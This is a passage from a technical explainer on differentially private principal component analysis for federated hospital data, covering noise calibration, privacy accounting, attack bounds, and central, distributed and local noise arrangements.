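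The analyst must either choose C without looking at the private records or use part of the privacy budget to look at them. Public data can help. *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (2025) uses a public dataset to transform the private records so that they vary about equally in every direction. A suitable bound then depends mainly on the number of measurements and records. A PCA would have to reverse the transformation afterwards, which magnifies the noise in some directions.

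Without public data, an analyst can use *CoinPress* (2020), which estimates averages and covariances privately with little prior knowledge of the data. Alternatively, the hospitals can rescale every record to length 1, one of the options Kim and Jung study, so nobody has to choose a bound.

### Centring and scaling

The average used for centring also comes from private data. If a published average from earlier research is close enough, using it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Otherwise, the hospitals can add noise to the sum of their records, which has sensitivity C, release the result, and centre on the average it gives. The privacy guarantee then has to cover both the sum and the matrix, and splitting the budget equally between them raises the noise in the matrix by a factor of √2.

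Kim and Jung warn that the noisy average also makes the components less accurate. This matters mainly for small studies. Centring on an average that is off by a vector e adds n·eeᵀ to the total matrix. In the 20-hospital example, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for both releases together, this extra matrix has a norm of about 0.3, which is negligible next to an eigengap of 1,000. With only 100 patients, the norm would be about 28, while all the eigenvalues would sum to at most 100.

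Kim and Jung avoid using the average by computing the matrix from differences between pairs of records, in which the average cancels. With the same clipping bound, this method needs at least twice the noise of a matrix centred on a fixed average. The method is also hard to use in a federated study, because no hospital can subtract its patients' records from another hospital's. Hospitals could use only pairs of their own records, but the matrix would then leave out the differences between hospitals.

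Analysts often also scale each measurement to a variance of 1, so that changing units doesn't change the components. *Duet* (2019), a programming language for writing private analyses, does this with a noisy clipping bound, average and scale for each measurement. With 100 measurements, this requires 300 noisy results, each of which uses some of the privacy budget.

In PCA, the diagonal of the noisy centred matrix already contains the sums of squares, so dividing each entry (j, k) by the square root of the product of diagonal entries j and k gives a noisy correlation matrix with no further privacy loss. Measurements that barely vary are better left out, because their diagonal entries are small and dividing by them magnifies the noise.

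Scaling by exact standard deviations before adding noise is unsafe, even if the analyst never publishes them. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) shows that one changed record can alter all n scaled records. The usual sensitivity calculation assumes that only one record changes. The possible change is largest for measurements that hardly vary. If only one of 10,000 patients has a certain diagnosis, the standard deviation of that column is 0.01, and removing the patient reduces it to zero.

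*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (Yun and Dudeja, 2025) replaces each value with its rank among all patients. Ranks have a known average and range, which makes it simple to centre, scale and bound the records. Removing one patient shifts the other patients' ranks slightly, but Yun and Dudeja prove that the resulting privacy loss becomes negligible in large datasets with many measurements. Their proof covers a different private PCA method, the exponential mechanism. In a federated study, the hospitals would also need a private way to rank patients across sites.

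### What ε means for a membership test

Suppose an attacker looks at the released result and decides whether Ann was in the data. In the definition of differential privacy, let S be the set of results for which the attacker says yes. The definition then gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

The true-positive rate is the chance that the attacker says Ann is in the data when she is, and the false-positive rate is the chance that the attacker says so when she isn't. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 2.7%. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

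Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives a second limit, which is included in the formula in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). For ε = 8, this limit is 99.97%, so a guarantee of ε = 8 alone allows an almost perfect test.

Gaussian noise protects better than this worst case. Let μ be the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation. The best possible test is then as hard as deciding, from a single number, whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the true-positive rate is at most

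Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ).

With δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27 and an ε of 8 to μ = 1.67. This table shows the highest possible true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with this ε | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| Gaussian noise with this ε | 2.0% | 25% |

These limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other record. At ε = 1, the attacker is hardly more likely to detect a member than to wrongly flag a non-member. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8, the attacker could still identify up to a quarter of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

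### What ε means for reconstruction

An attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately can also run a membership test. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows all records but one and has two candidates for the last. If the reconstruction is off by less than half the distance between the candidates, the candidate nearer to it is the true record. A guarantee strong enough to prevent this test therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction. Balle and colleagues add that an ε too large to stop the test may still stop reconstruction, because there are usually far more than two possible records.

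Kulynych and colleagues turn this into numbers. If an attacker could guess a value correctly with probability b before the release, the chance of success afterwards is at most the true-positive rate allowed at a false-positive rate of b. For Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives:

| Chance of guessing correctly before the release | Limit with ε = 1 | Limit with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, such as a yes/no diagnosis | 61% | 95% |
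| 1 in 10,000, such as a rare combination of values | 0.03% | 2% |

An ε of 8 may therefore leave a single yes/no diagnosis almost unprotected while making a whole record hard to recover. Using the full curve instead of ε alone can give a much lower limit on an attacker's success. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which have an ε of 10.6, a standard analysis allows an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute to rise by more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues use the full curve and limit the rise to 52 points.

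*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) shows that no attack can reconstruct a record accurately if the privacy loss ρ is far below the number of measurements d and the measurements vary independently enough. For Gaussian noise, ρ equals μ²/2, which is about 1.4 at ε = 8. If the measurements are independent and normal with equal variance, the attacker's average squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error from guessing the average record. With 100 measurements and ε = 8, this factor is about 97%, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the record as a whole.

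This is less reassuring for PCA, which people use because their measurements are not independent. If the records lie in a space of s dimensions, s replaces d in the formula. With s = 2, the minimum error falls to 25% at ε = 8 but is still 96% at ε = 1.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also built an attack that works when ρ is far above d or s. It targets linear regression, so it doesn't prove that an attack on private PCA would work equally well. But in their tests with photographs, the attacker ran a PCA on the known records to find the directions in which the unknown record probably varied. Published principal components could help an attacker in a similar way.

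Levi and Dagan (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that membership tests can also lead to reconstruction. The attacker lists possible records, tests each one and keeps those that pass. Because the list is long, the test must have an extremely low false-positive rate. For 10,000 records and a failure probability of about 1%, their theorem uses a list of ten billion candidates and a false-positive rate of about one in a trillion. The theorem also assumes that the attacker designs the distribution of the data, so it describes a worst case rather than the likely risk to a typical hospital.

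The list is much shorter when the records contain only a few yes/no features. Ten such features allow 1,024 different records. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 0.1 false alarms over the whole list. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8, the test could find at most 2% of the members, or about 10 of 500 patients. At ε = 1, it would find fewer than one patient on average.

### Adding up several releases

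Every noisy result computed from the private records adds to the privacy loss, including each round of subspace iteration. For Gaussian noise the rule is simple. If release i has sensitivity Δᵢ and noise with standard deviation σᵢ, all the releases together have

μ = √((Δ₁/σ₁)² + (Δ₂/σ₂)² + …).

Koskela and colleagues convert this combined μ into ε and δ with the formula

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

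If a single release has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, two releases together have an ε of about 1.5, ten have about 3.6 and a hundred have about 14. Adding the values of ε would give 2, 10 and 100. The rule still holds if an analyst uses one noisy result to decide what to compute next, as long as the sensitivities and noise levels are fixed in advance.

The formula also shows how much weaker the guarantee is for a patient with several records when the noise is set to protect single records. A patient with ten identical records of length C has ten times the assumed sensitivity, so μ rises tenfold. If a single release has ε = 1 per record, that patient's ε is 14, the same as for a patient with one record after a hundred such releases.

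### Common accounting errors

A correct formula does not help if the analyst leaves something out of it. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call such practical pitfalls "privacy hazards". In a private PCA, a reader can often spot them in the description of the method:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Clipping bound taken from the private records | C is the longest record or a percentile of the lengths, and no budget went into finding it |
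| Number of components chosen from exact eigenvalues | The analyst kept "enough components for 90% of the variation" |
| Exact centring or scaling | The analyst standardised the data before the private step |
| Uncounted reruns | The analyst tried several settings but reports ε for one run |
| Exact eigenvalues published | Precise percentages of variation accompany components from a noisy method |
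| Exact individual positions published | A scatter plot has one point per patient |

If the analyst chooses the clipping bound C from the data, the noise level alone can reveal whether a patient is in the dataset. Suppose one patient's record has length 12 and no other record is longer than 3. If the analyst sets C to the longest length, the published standard deviation of the noise is at least 16 times larger with that patient than without.

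The number of components needs the same care. In one set of experiments, Koskela and colleagues set it to 1.2 times the number of image classes, which reveals nothing about the images. They note that choosing it privately would add another term to the formula for μ.

Reruns are harder to detect because the published result may look the same as one from a single run. Koskela and colleagues average their results over five runs, which is harmless for public benchmark data. A hospital that looked at five noisy results before publishing the best one should multiply μ by √5.

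Computing eigenvalues from the noisy total matrix causes no further privacy loss. But some private methods produce only the directions of the components, so the analyst has to return to the records and compute vᵀXᵀXv to measure the variation along a component v. Removing patient x changes this number by (vᵀx)², the square of that patient's position along the component. Koskela and colleagues therefore add noise to these quantities too and count them as a separate release.

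Publishing each person's position along the components is the easiest mistake to make, because a scatter plot of those positions is often the purpose of the analysis. Yun and Dudeja plot the 2,504 people in their 1000 Genomes data along noisy components. Those data are public, but the privacy guarantee would not cover such a plot of private records.

A correct ε for one release can mislead if the releases continue indefinitely. According to Cyffers, Apple's first use of differential privacy allowed each person an ε of 16 per day, which by simple addition is 480 after 30 days.

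## Adding noise to the covariance matrix

The simplest private PCA has a trusted server that collects the exact total matrix and adds noise to it once. Dwork, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Analyze Gauss*, worked out how accurate this procedure is. It has four steps:

1. Clip every record x to length at most C.
2. Add up xxᵀ over all records to get the total matrix A.
3. Draw a normal value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for every entry on and above the diagonal, copy the values above the diagonal to their mirror positions, and add the resulting symmetric matrix E to A.
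4. Compute the eigenvectors of A + E and keep the top k.

One record changes A by at most C², so ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require σ = 3.73·C² by the exact formula for Gaussian noise. Many papers use a shorter formula, σ = C²·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which gives σ = 4.84·C², 30% more noise than necessary. The proof of the shorter formula covers only ε below 1. At ε = 10 the formula adds too little noise, so the true δ is 2.3×10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵.

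Step 4 causes no further privacy loss because it does not access the records. The analyst can also try several values of k on the noisy matrix without further loss.

In the four-patient example, every centred record has length √5. Setting C = √5 gives σ = 18.7, which is larger than any entry of the matrix with rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). Suppose the server draws noise with rows (−12, 9) and (9, 20). The noisy matrix then has rows (−2, 17) and (17, 30), and its first eigenvector is about (0.40, 0.92), 22 degrees from the true direction. Its second eigenvalue is about −9, whereas the eigenvalues of the original matrix are sums of squares and cannot be negative. Four patients are far too few for an accurate private PCA at ε = 1.

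In 2005, Avrim Blum, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kobbi Nissim proposed adding noise to the covariance matrix as part of SuLQ, a framework for answering questions about a database with noisy sums. They added independent noise to each of the d² entries, and a 2006 paper reduced the noise the method needed. "Analyze Gauss", published by Dwork and colleagues in 2014, changed the procedure only slightly. Its main contribution was a better analysis, which showed that when the eigengap is large, the components are much more accurate than earlier bounds suggested.

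Copying the noise across the diagonal adds slightly more noise than the privacy guarantee requires. If the server instead adds independent noise to all d² entries, the sensitivity is still C² and the guarantee is the same. The server can then average each entry with its mirror image, which reduces the off-diagonal noise to σ/√2 without weakening the guarantee. Kim and Jung's method uses this smaller noise, which makes the error in the components about 29% smaller, but the figures below are for Dwork and colleagues' version.

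### How far the components turn

The spectral norm of E, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, measures how much the noise can disturb A. The squared entries of E add up to about d²σ². The squares of its d eigenvalues have the same sum, so a typical eigenvalue is about σ√d in absolute value. Random matrix theory shows that the largest is about twice that, 2σ√d. In the 20-hospital example, with C = 1 and 100 measurements, the spectral norm is about 2 × 3.73 × 10, or 75.

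The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far this noise can turn the first component. The noise can raise the second eigenvalue by at most 75, which leaves at least 925 of the eigengap of 1,000. The sine of the angle between the true and noisy first components is then at most 75/925 ≈ 0.08, so the component turns by less than 5 degrees.

It usually turns much less. To a first approximation, the noise pushes the first component towards another eigenvector vⱼ by vⱼᵀEv₁/(λ₁ − λⱼ). The numerator has a standard deviation of about σ, so adding up the squares over all other eigenvectors gives

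sin²θ ≈ σ²/(λ₁ − λ₂)² + σ²/(λ₁ − λ₃)² + …

The first two eigenvalues are 2,000 and 1,000. If the other 7,000 units of variation are spread evenly over the remaining 98 directions, most of the differences in this formula are near 1,930, and the angle is about 1.1 degrees. If the records are roughly normal, the exact component of 10,000 patients typically differs from that of the population they came from by about 1.4 degrees, so the noise causes no more error for these hospitals than sampling does.

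| Data | Noise (2σ√d) | Eigengap | Guaranteed limit | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hospitals, 100 measurements | 75 | 1,000 | 5° | 1° |
| One hospital alone, 100 measurements | 75 | 50 | none | 22° |
| 20 hospitals, 10,000 measurements | 750 | 1,000 | none | 11° |

The second row is for a hospital whose 500 patients vary in the same way as the whole group. Its eigenvalues are a twentieth as large, but the noise stays the same because it still has to hide one patient. In the third row, the eigenvalues are the same as in the first, but the noise is larger because it grows with √d.

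Adding patients increases the eigengap and leaves the noise unchanged, so the angle caused by the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so it is the larger of the two in a large enough study.

The noise affects the components' direction more than the amount of variation they capture. In the first row, the noisy component captures about 0.7 units less variation than the true component, which captures 2,000. For the single hospital, the loss is about 14 units out of 100.

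Dwork and colleagues proved that, without an eigengap, the variation captured by k noisy components falls by at most order kσ√d. With a large eigengap, the loss is at most of order kσ²d divided by the eigengap. If the first two eigenvalues are almost equal, the noise may rotate the first component far towards the second, but the variation it captures hardly changes.

### Eigenvalues that look too large

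The first eigenvalue of the noisy matrix A + E is the largest value of vᵀ(A + E)v over all unit vectors v. It is therefore at least as large as the value at the first eigenvector of A, which is λ₁ on average. The noisy eigenvalue tends to be too large because the maximizing direction depends partly on the noise.

When an eigenvalue λ is larger than σ√d and most of the others are near zero, its noisy version is about

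λ̂ = λ + σ²d/λ.

For the single hospital, this turns 100 into 114 and 50 into 78. The analyst can undo the inflation by solving for λ:

λ = (λ̂ + √(λ̂² − 4σ²d))/2.

With λ̂ = 114, the correction gives 100 again. It causes no additional privacy loss because σ and d are public. For the 20 hospitals together, the correction is less than 1 for the first eigenvalue and about 1.4 for the second.

The formula cannot recover true eigenvalues below σ√d, which is 37 here. Noise alone produces eigenvalues of up to about 75, so a true eigenvalue of 30 cannot be distinguished from noise. A component whose noisy eigenvalue is near or below 2σ√d is best left out.

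Another option is to use some of the privacy budget to measure v̂ᵀAv̂, the variation along the noisy component v̂, with fresh noise. For the single hospital, the average answer would be about 86 instead of 100, which is accurate because the noisy component captures only that much variation.

The noise also makes some eigenvalues negative. *Differentially Private High Dimensional Sparse Covariance Matrix Estimation* (Wang and Xu, 2019) sets them to zero, which is fine if the next step requires a valid covariance matrix. But it distorts the percentage of variation that each component appears to explain. About half of the single hospital's noisy eigenvalues are negative, and the positive ones add up to roughly 1,900, although the true total is at most 500. If that total is 500, the first component would appear to explain 6% of the variation instead of 20%. The sum of the noisy diagonal is a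 much better denominator, because the errors in its entries largely cancel and the sum's standard deviation is only 37.

### Data that keep arriving

If a study publishes new components every day, each patient contributes to every release after joining. Keeping the original ε over 1,024 days would take 32 times as much noise in each release. The server could instead publish one noisy matrix for each day's new patients, so that everyone contributes only once. But the sum of these matrices on the last day would contain the noise of all 1,024, which is again 32 times as much as in a single matrix.

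Dwork and colleagues use a binary tree to avoid both problems. The server computes a noisy matrix for each day, each pair of days, each block of four, and so on up to the whole period. Each patient contributes to 11 of these matrices, so each one needs √11 times the usual noise. The server can compute the total up to any day by adding at most ten of them. For day 7, for example, it adds the matrices for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7. The noise in a total is therefore at most √110 (about 10) times that in a single release. For 12 monthly releases the tree is not worth using, because adding up 12 separate matrices increases the noise only 3.5 times.

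### Drawing a component at random

Some organisations cannot accept a δ above zero. *Retraction for Symmetric Matrix Perturbation for Differentially-Private Principal Component Analysis, ICASSP 2016* (2017), which withdraws a method with δ = 0, explains that a "failure probability" can conflict with policies shaped by lawyers.

Unlike Gaussian noise, Laplace noise doesn't require a positive δ, but its size depends on the sum of the absolute changes in the entries instead of the root of the sum of their squares. With 100 measurements and C = 1, the sum of absolute changes can reach 50.5, so at ε = 1 each entry needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 71, compared with 3.7 for Gaussian noise. In the 20-hospital example, the Laplace noise would typically turn the first component by 22 degrees.

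In 2012 Kamalika Chaudhuri, Anand Sarwate and Kaushik Sinha proposed a better method for δ = 0, based on the exponential mechanism. The exponential mechanism gives every possible output a score and picks one at random, with higher scores more likely. For the first component, the possible outputs are all directions v of length 1, and the score is vᵀAv, the variation along v. The server draws v with probability density proportional to

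exp(ε · vᵀAv/C²).

Adding a patient x raises the score of v by (vᵀx)², which lies between 0 and C². The expression above therefore grows by a factor between 1 and e^ε for every direction, and so does its total over all directions. The probability density of any particular v, which is the ratio of the two, changes by at most a factor of e^ε. This is exactly the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. (If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a patient, the ε in the formula must be halved.)

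When the eigengap is large, the drawn component captures about (d − 1)/(2ε) units less variation than the true one. In the 20-hospital example, the loss is about 50 units of 2,000, and the typical angle between the two components is 9 degrees. This is much smaller than the angle with Laplace noise, but much larger than the 1 degree that Gaussian noise achieves with δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding patients also helps less, because the angle shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

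The method is difficult to use in federated PCA. The score vᵀAv is the sum of each client's vᵀAⱼv, but the random draw depends on the total matrix. If each hospital drew a direction from its own matrix, the sum of the 20 directions would not follow the right distribution. Clients can add normal noise separately, because the sum of independent normal values is itself normal. Koskela and colleagues therefore set exponential-mechanism methods aside as incompatible with secure aggregation. Someone would have to hold the exact total matrix, or the clients would have to carry out the draw under encryption.

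### What no private method can avoid

Dwork and colleagues also proved that no other private method can do much better than theirs on every dataset. For ε = 1 and δ = 1/d², every private method loses at least about k√d units of variation on some dataset, up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the loss from Gaussian noise when there is no eigengap.

Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, which were invented to catch people who make pirate copies. Each customer's copy of a film, for example, contains a different hidden codeword of +1s and −1s. Several customers may compare their copies and mix the codewords, but they cannot detect the hidden values where all their codewords agree. With a good code, any mixture that keeps nearly all of these shared values can be traced to at least one of the customers who made it.

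Suppose the codewords are patients' records, padded with many extra 1s and scaled to length 1. In every position where all the patients' records have the same sign, the first principal component must have that sign too. Its signs therefore form a valid pirate codeword, from which the tracing procedure can identify someone in the dataset. Differential privacy rules this out, so no differentially private method can find an accurate first component for these data.

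The dataset in this proof has only about √d/log d patients, yet its eigengap is at least seven-eighths of the number of patients. An eigengap that is large relative to the number of patients therefore does not help if there are too few patients. With 20,000 genes, √d is about 141, so a gene clinic with 20 patients cannot get a reliable private PCA unless its data have special structure that a method can use.

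These worst cases are built from codewords, not real patient records. *DP-PCA* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2022) considers records that are independent draws from one distribution. For normally distributed records and δ = 0, it proves that the angle caused by privacy is at least of order d/(εn) times a factor that depends on the first two eigenvalues.

If extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, the error bound is of order √(ln(1/δ)/(εn)) when there are many measurements. Reducing the error tenfold may then take 100 times as many patients instead of ten times as many.

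### Using the randomness of the data

Analyze Gauss does not reach the d/(εn) limit for normally distributed data. If each of d measurements has a variance of about 1, a typical record has length √d, so C² must be about d to avoid clipping most records. The noise then has a spectral norm of order d·√d/ε, while the eigengap is of order n. The angle is therefore of order d^1.5/(εn), which is √d times the limit.

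This matters most when there are many measurements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error from Analyze Gauss is smaller than the sampling error √(d/n) when there are more than d²/ε² patients. At ε = 1, this threshold is 10,000 patients for 100 measurements and 400 million for 20,000 genes. A method that reached the limit would need only d/ε² patients, or 20,000 for the gene study.

Liu and colleagues reach the limit for the first component, up to logarithmic factors, assuming the records come from a distribution without heavy tails, such as a normal one. Their algorithm goes through the records in batches and adds noise to products of the form xxᵀw, where w is the current estimate of the component, and it never releases the matrix. For normal data, these products have a length of about √d instead of d, which accounts for the improvement.

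The algorithm also privately estimates how much the products in a batch differ from one another, and limits each product's distance from the batch's centre rather than from zero. If every record is either v or −v plus a little random variation, the products are nearly identical, so hiding one requires very little noise. A method that clips around zero would add noise as if each product could vary by its full length.

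The privacy guarantee holds for any data, but the accuracy result depends on the assumptions and requires at least exp(κ²) records, where κ is λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂). In the 20-hospital example, κ is 2, so the requirement is only 55 records. With eigenvalues of 2,000 and 1,600, κ would be 5 and the requirement would be 72 billion records. Liu and colleagues can remove this condition by accepting an extra error term. They support the method with proofs and report no experiments in the main text.

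### A few strong directions in even noise

Cai, Xia and Zha (2024), in *Optimal Differentially Private PCA and Estimation for Spiked Covariance Matrices*, assume more about the data and get more accuracy in return. In the spiked covariance model, the records vary strongly along k directions and equally little along all the others. Let s be the ratio of the small variance to the extra variance along the strong directions. For methods that are private under this model, the best achievable privacy error is of order

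(s + √s) · d√k/(εn),

where Liu and colleagues' bound for one component has 1 + s in place of s + √s. If the strong directions have 100 times the variance of the background, s is 0.01 and the new bound is about nine times smaller.

Cai and colleagues' method computes the exact principal components, adds noise to the projection matrix VVᵀ, and takes the eigenvectors of the result. If the data follow the assumed model, replacing one patient barely changes the components, so little noise is needed. They report that the method outperformed Analyze Gauss and DP-PCA in simulations and on real data, particularly when the number of measurements was large relative to the number of records.

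This comparison favours Cai and colleagues' method because its privacy guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the records come from the assumed model. The definition of neighbouring datasets replaces a patient with another random draw from the same distribution, and the method does not clip the records. A patient with a rare disease and extreme measurements might therefore rotate the principal components much further than the noise can hide, and such patients most need protection. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is not worst-case, and say they decided against clipping because it would have made the estimates much less accurate.

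Düngler and Sanyal (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Adaptive Private k-PCA*, object that nobody can generally check privately whether the data fit the model. They also show that the weaker guarantee is unnecessary, because their method's guarantee holds for any data. The method works in batches like that of Liu and colleagues but updates all k components together. For records without heavy tails, its privacy error is of order dk/(εn), compared with d^1.5·k/(εn) for older methods, and it does not need exp(κ²) records. A second version matches Cai and colleagues' lower bound under the spiked model, up to logarithmic factors. The first version performed well on simulated data, but nobody has yet tested how much of its advantage remains on patient records.

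When the eigengap is large, one patient's data cannot change the components' directions much, so the server can add noise to the components instead of the matrix. *Smooth Sensitivity Based Approach for Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2017) does this, scaling the noise to the eigengap. But the eigengap also depends on the patients' data, so the amount of noise can leak information. Dwork and colleagues suggest a safer method, a variant of "propose-test-release" in which the server uses a noisy test to check that the eigengap is large enough, and releases the components only if it passes. They recommend this mainly to save computing time and avoid releasing a d×d matrix.

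The results in two papers from September 2026 don't require an eigengap because they measure only how much variation the first component captures. In *Gap-free Differentially Private PCA for Gaussian Data*, Ene and Nguyen (2026) show that, up to logarithmic factors, d/α² + d/(εα) normally distributed records are enough to capture a share 1 − α of the largest possible variation. For d = 100 measurements, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first term is 10,000 and the second, the extra records needed for privacy, is only 1,000. *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates* (2026) gives a similar result for the broader class of sub-Gaussian distributions, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution.

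### Components spread over many measurements

Other methods rely on the structure of the components or of the matrix. The coherence of a component v is d times its largest squared entry. For d = 100, it ranges from 1, when every entry is 0.1, to 100, when the component consists of a single measurement.

d'Orsi and Novikov (2025), in *Tight Differentially Private PCA via Matrix Coherence*, show that low coherence can remove the dependence on d. For the first component of a symmetric matrix with coherence μ, their error is of order

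√(μ + ln(1/δ)) · √(ln(1/δ))/(ε · eigengap).

When μ = d, this error is roughly that of Analyze Gauss, and when μ is near 1, it does not grow with the number of measurements. The method requires low coherence only for the components the analyst keeps, whereas earlier methods required it for every eigenvector. The paper proves these results but does not test the method on data.

In its basic form, however, the guarantee protects only a single entry of the matrix, which may change by at most 1. Changing one entry affects a component only through the component's values at that entry's row and column, which are small when the component is spread out. Adding a whole patient record x changes the total matrix by xxᵀ, and x may point along the component however evenly the component is spread, so low coherence does not limit that patient's effect. The result is useful for hiding one rating in a table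 of ratings, or one connection in a network, but it cannot replace Analyze Gauss for protecting patients.

Wang and Xu assume instead that each measurement correlates with at most s others. After adding noise to the covariance matrix, they set all small entries to zero, since most of those contain only noise. Their error bound grows only with the logarithm of d, but it shrinks more slowly as patients are added. Ignoring constants, it is lower than their bound for adding noise alone only if d exceeds s²·n·ln d. For 200 patients and s = 5, that requires more than about 55,000 measurements. They tested the method on synthetic data only.

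### Outliers

A few faulty records can reduce accuracy more than the added noise does. Kim and Jung's pairwise method limits their effect by scaling down large differences between patients' records. It also works for heavy-tailed elliptical distributions, for which the accuracy guarantees of Liu and colleagues' methods no longer hold.

By their calculation, the method needs 2.8 times as much noise as centring the matrix on a fixed average would with the same clipping bound. If the variation is spread over all d measurements, the privacy error is still of order d^1.5/(εn), so the method is more robust but its error scales no better.

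In simulations, Kim and Jung's method recovered the components more accurately than its competitors when the data were heavy-tailed or contaminated. Otherwise, a hospital would do better to clip records around a good public average and use Analyze Gauss, which is also easier to federate. Koskela and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues' method does not split into a sum over clients either.

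## Who adds the noise and how much accuracy that costs

Analyze Gauss needs a server that the hospitals trust with the exact total matrix. Hospitals without such a server can add noise to their own matrices before sending them. The accuracy then depends on whether the server can see the individual messages.

### Three arrangements

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise that the total matrix needs. In the 20-hospital example it is 3.73 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The variances of independent noise terms add up, so for N clients the options compare as follows:

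- Central noise: a trusted server adds noise with variance σ² once.
- Distributed noise: each client adds noise with variance σ²/N, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum. The N shares add up to σ².
- Local noise: the server sees every message, so each client adds the full σ². The sum carries Nσ².

This table shows the result for an eigengap of 1,000, with noise given as standard deviations per entry:

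| Arrangement | Noise in each message | Noise in the total | Spectral norm of the noise | Typical angle of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 3.73 | 75 | 1° |
| Distributed, 20 hospitals | 0.83 | 3.73 | 75 | 1° |
| Local, 20 hospitals | 3.73 | 16.7 | 335 | 5° |
| Local, 10,000 patients | 3.73 | 373 | 7,500 | close to random |

Twenty hospitals could tolerate local noise. The noisy first component captures about 14 units less variation than the true one, which captures 2,000. To bring the noisy component back to within 1 degree of the true one, each hospital would need about 2,200 patients instead of 500. With N hospitals, local noise requires √N times as many patients per hospital for the same accuracy.

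The last row describes a study in which every patient's phone sends its own noisy matrix. The largest true eigenvalue is 2,000, but an eigenvalue must exceed σ√d, here 3,730, before its component can be distinguished from the noise. The study would need about 35,000 patients to reach that point, and 100 million to match the accuracy of a trusted server with 10,000. The real threshold and patient counts are higher, because the noise must be √2 times larger. A message from Ann's phone shows the server that she took part, so the guarantee has to compare two possible records from her instead of her presence and absence.

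### The same ε against different observers

All four rows have ε = 1, but the guarantee applies against different observers. When the 20 hospitals add noise locally, ε = 1 holds against the server. Someone who sees only the finished components faces 4.5 times as much noise as the server does, which gives an ε of about 0.2.

With distributed noise, ε = 1 holds only for the sum. If the masks failed and the server saw a single hospital's message, that hospital's noise of 0.83 would weaken its patients' protection to ε = 5.4. With 10,000 phones, each would add noise of only 0.037, and the leading eigenvector of one phone's noisy matrix would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the patient's record.

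A consortium with few members could skip the cryptography if its hospitals accept ε = 5.4 towards the server and want ε = 1 towards everyone else. Each hospital would add its small share of the noise and send its matrix to the server openly.

### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo m, but normal noise isn't limited to whole numbers. Rounding each noisy entry before sending it means the usual privacy proof no longer applies. That proof covers the exact noisy sum and anything computed from it, but the server receives a sum of rounded values, which can't be computed from the exact sum.

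Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) closed this gap in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* by using the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number x a probability proportional to exp(−x²/(2s²)). In their method, each client scales and rounds its numbers, adds discrete Gaussian noise, and then reduces the result modulo m.

Unlike the sum of two normal values, which is normal, the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not quite a discrete Gaussian, and some earlier work overlooked this. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is tiny. For two terms with a variance of 3 each, no probability is off by more than about one part in a trillion. The discrepancy is far smaller still in the earlier example, where the scale factor of 65,536 gives each hospital's noise a standard deviation of about 55,000 steps.

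The rounding is random. A value of 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, so the result is correct on average. But rounding can move every entry by up to one step, which slightly raises the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the matrix. In the 20-hospital example, the sensitivity rises from 1 to at most 1.0015. Coarser steps would raise it more and require more noise.

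Phones may need to round coarsely to save bandwidth. To make this workable, all clients apply the same random rotation to their lists before rounding, which spreads a few large entries evenly over the whole list. The sum then fits into a smaller modulus, and the server reverses the rotation. In tests on estimating an average, 16 bits per number nearly matched the accuracy of continuous noise added by a trusted server. That would halve the size of a message that uses 32 bits per number, though a matrix for 20,000 genes would still take about 400 megabytes.

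### When some of the noise is missing

If half of the 20 hospitals drop out after everyone has agreed on the noise shares, the summed noise has only half the intended variance, and ε rises from 1 to about 1.5. Collusion has the same effect. If ten hospitals tell the server what noise they added, the server can subtract it, leaving only the other ten shares as protection. If 19 collude, the last hospital is protected only by its own share, and ε rises to 5.4. Kairouz and colleagues therefore count only trustworthy clients in their privacy theorem.

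The remedy is to plan for fewer shares. If the consortium is sure of h honest hospitals that stay to the end, each hospital adds variance σ²/h:

| Honest hospitals assumed | Noise added by each | Spectral norm if all 20 take part |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 75 |
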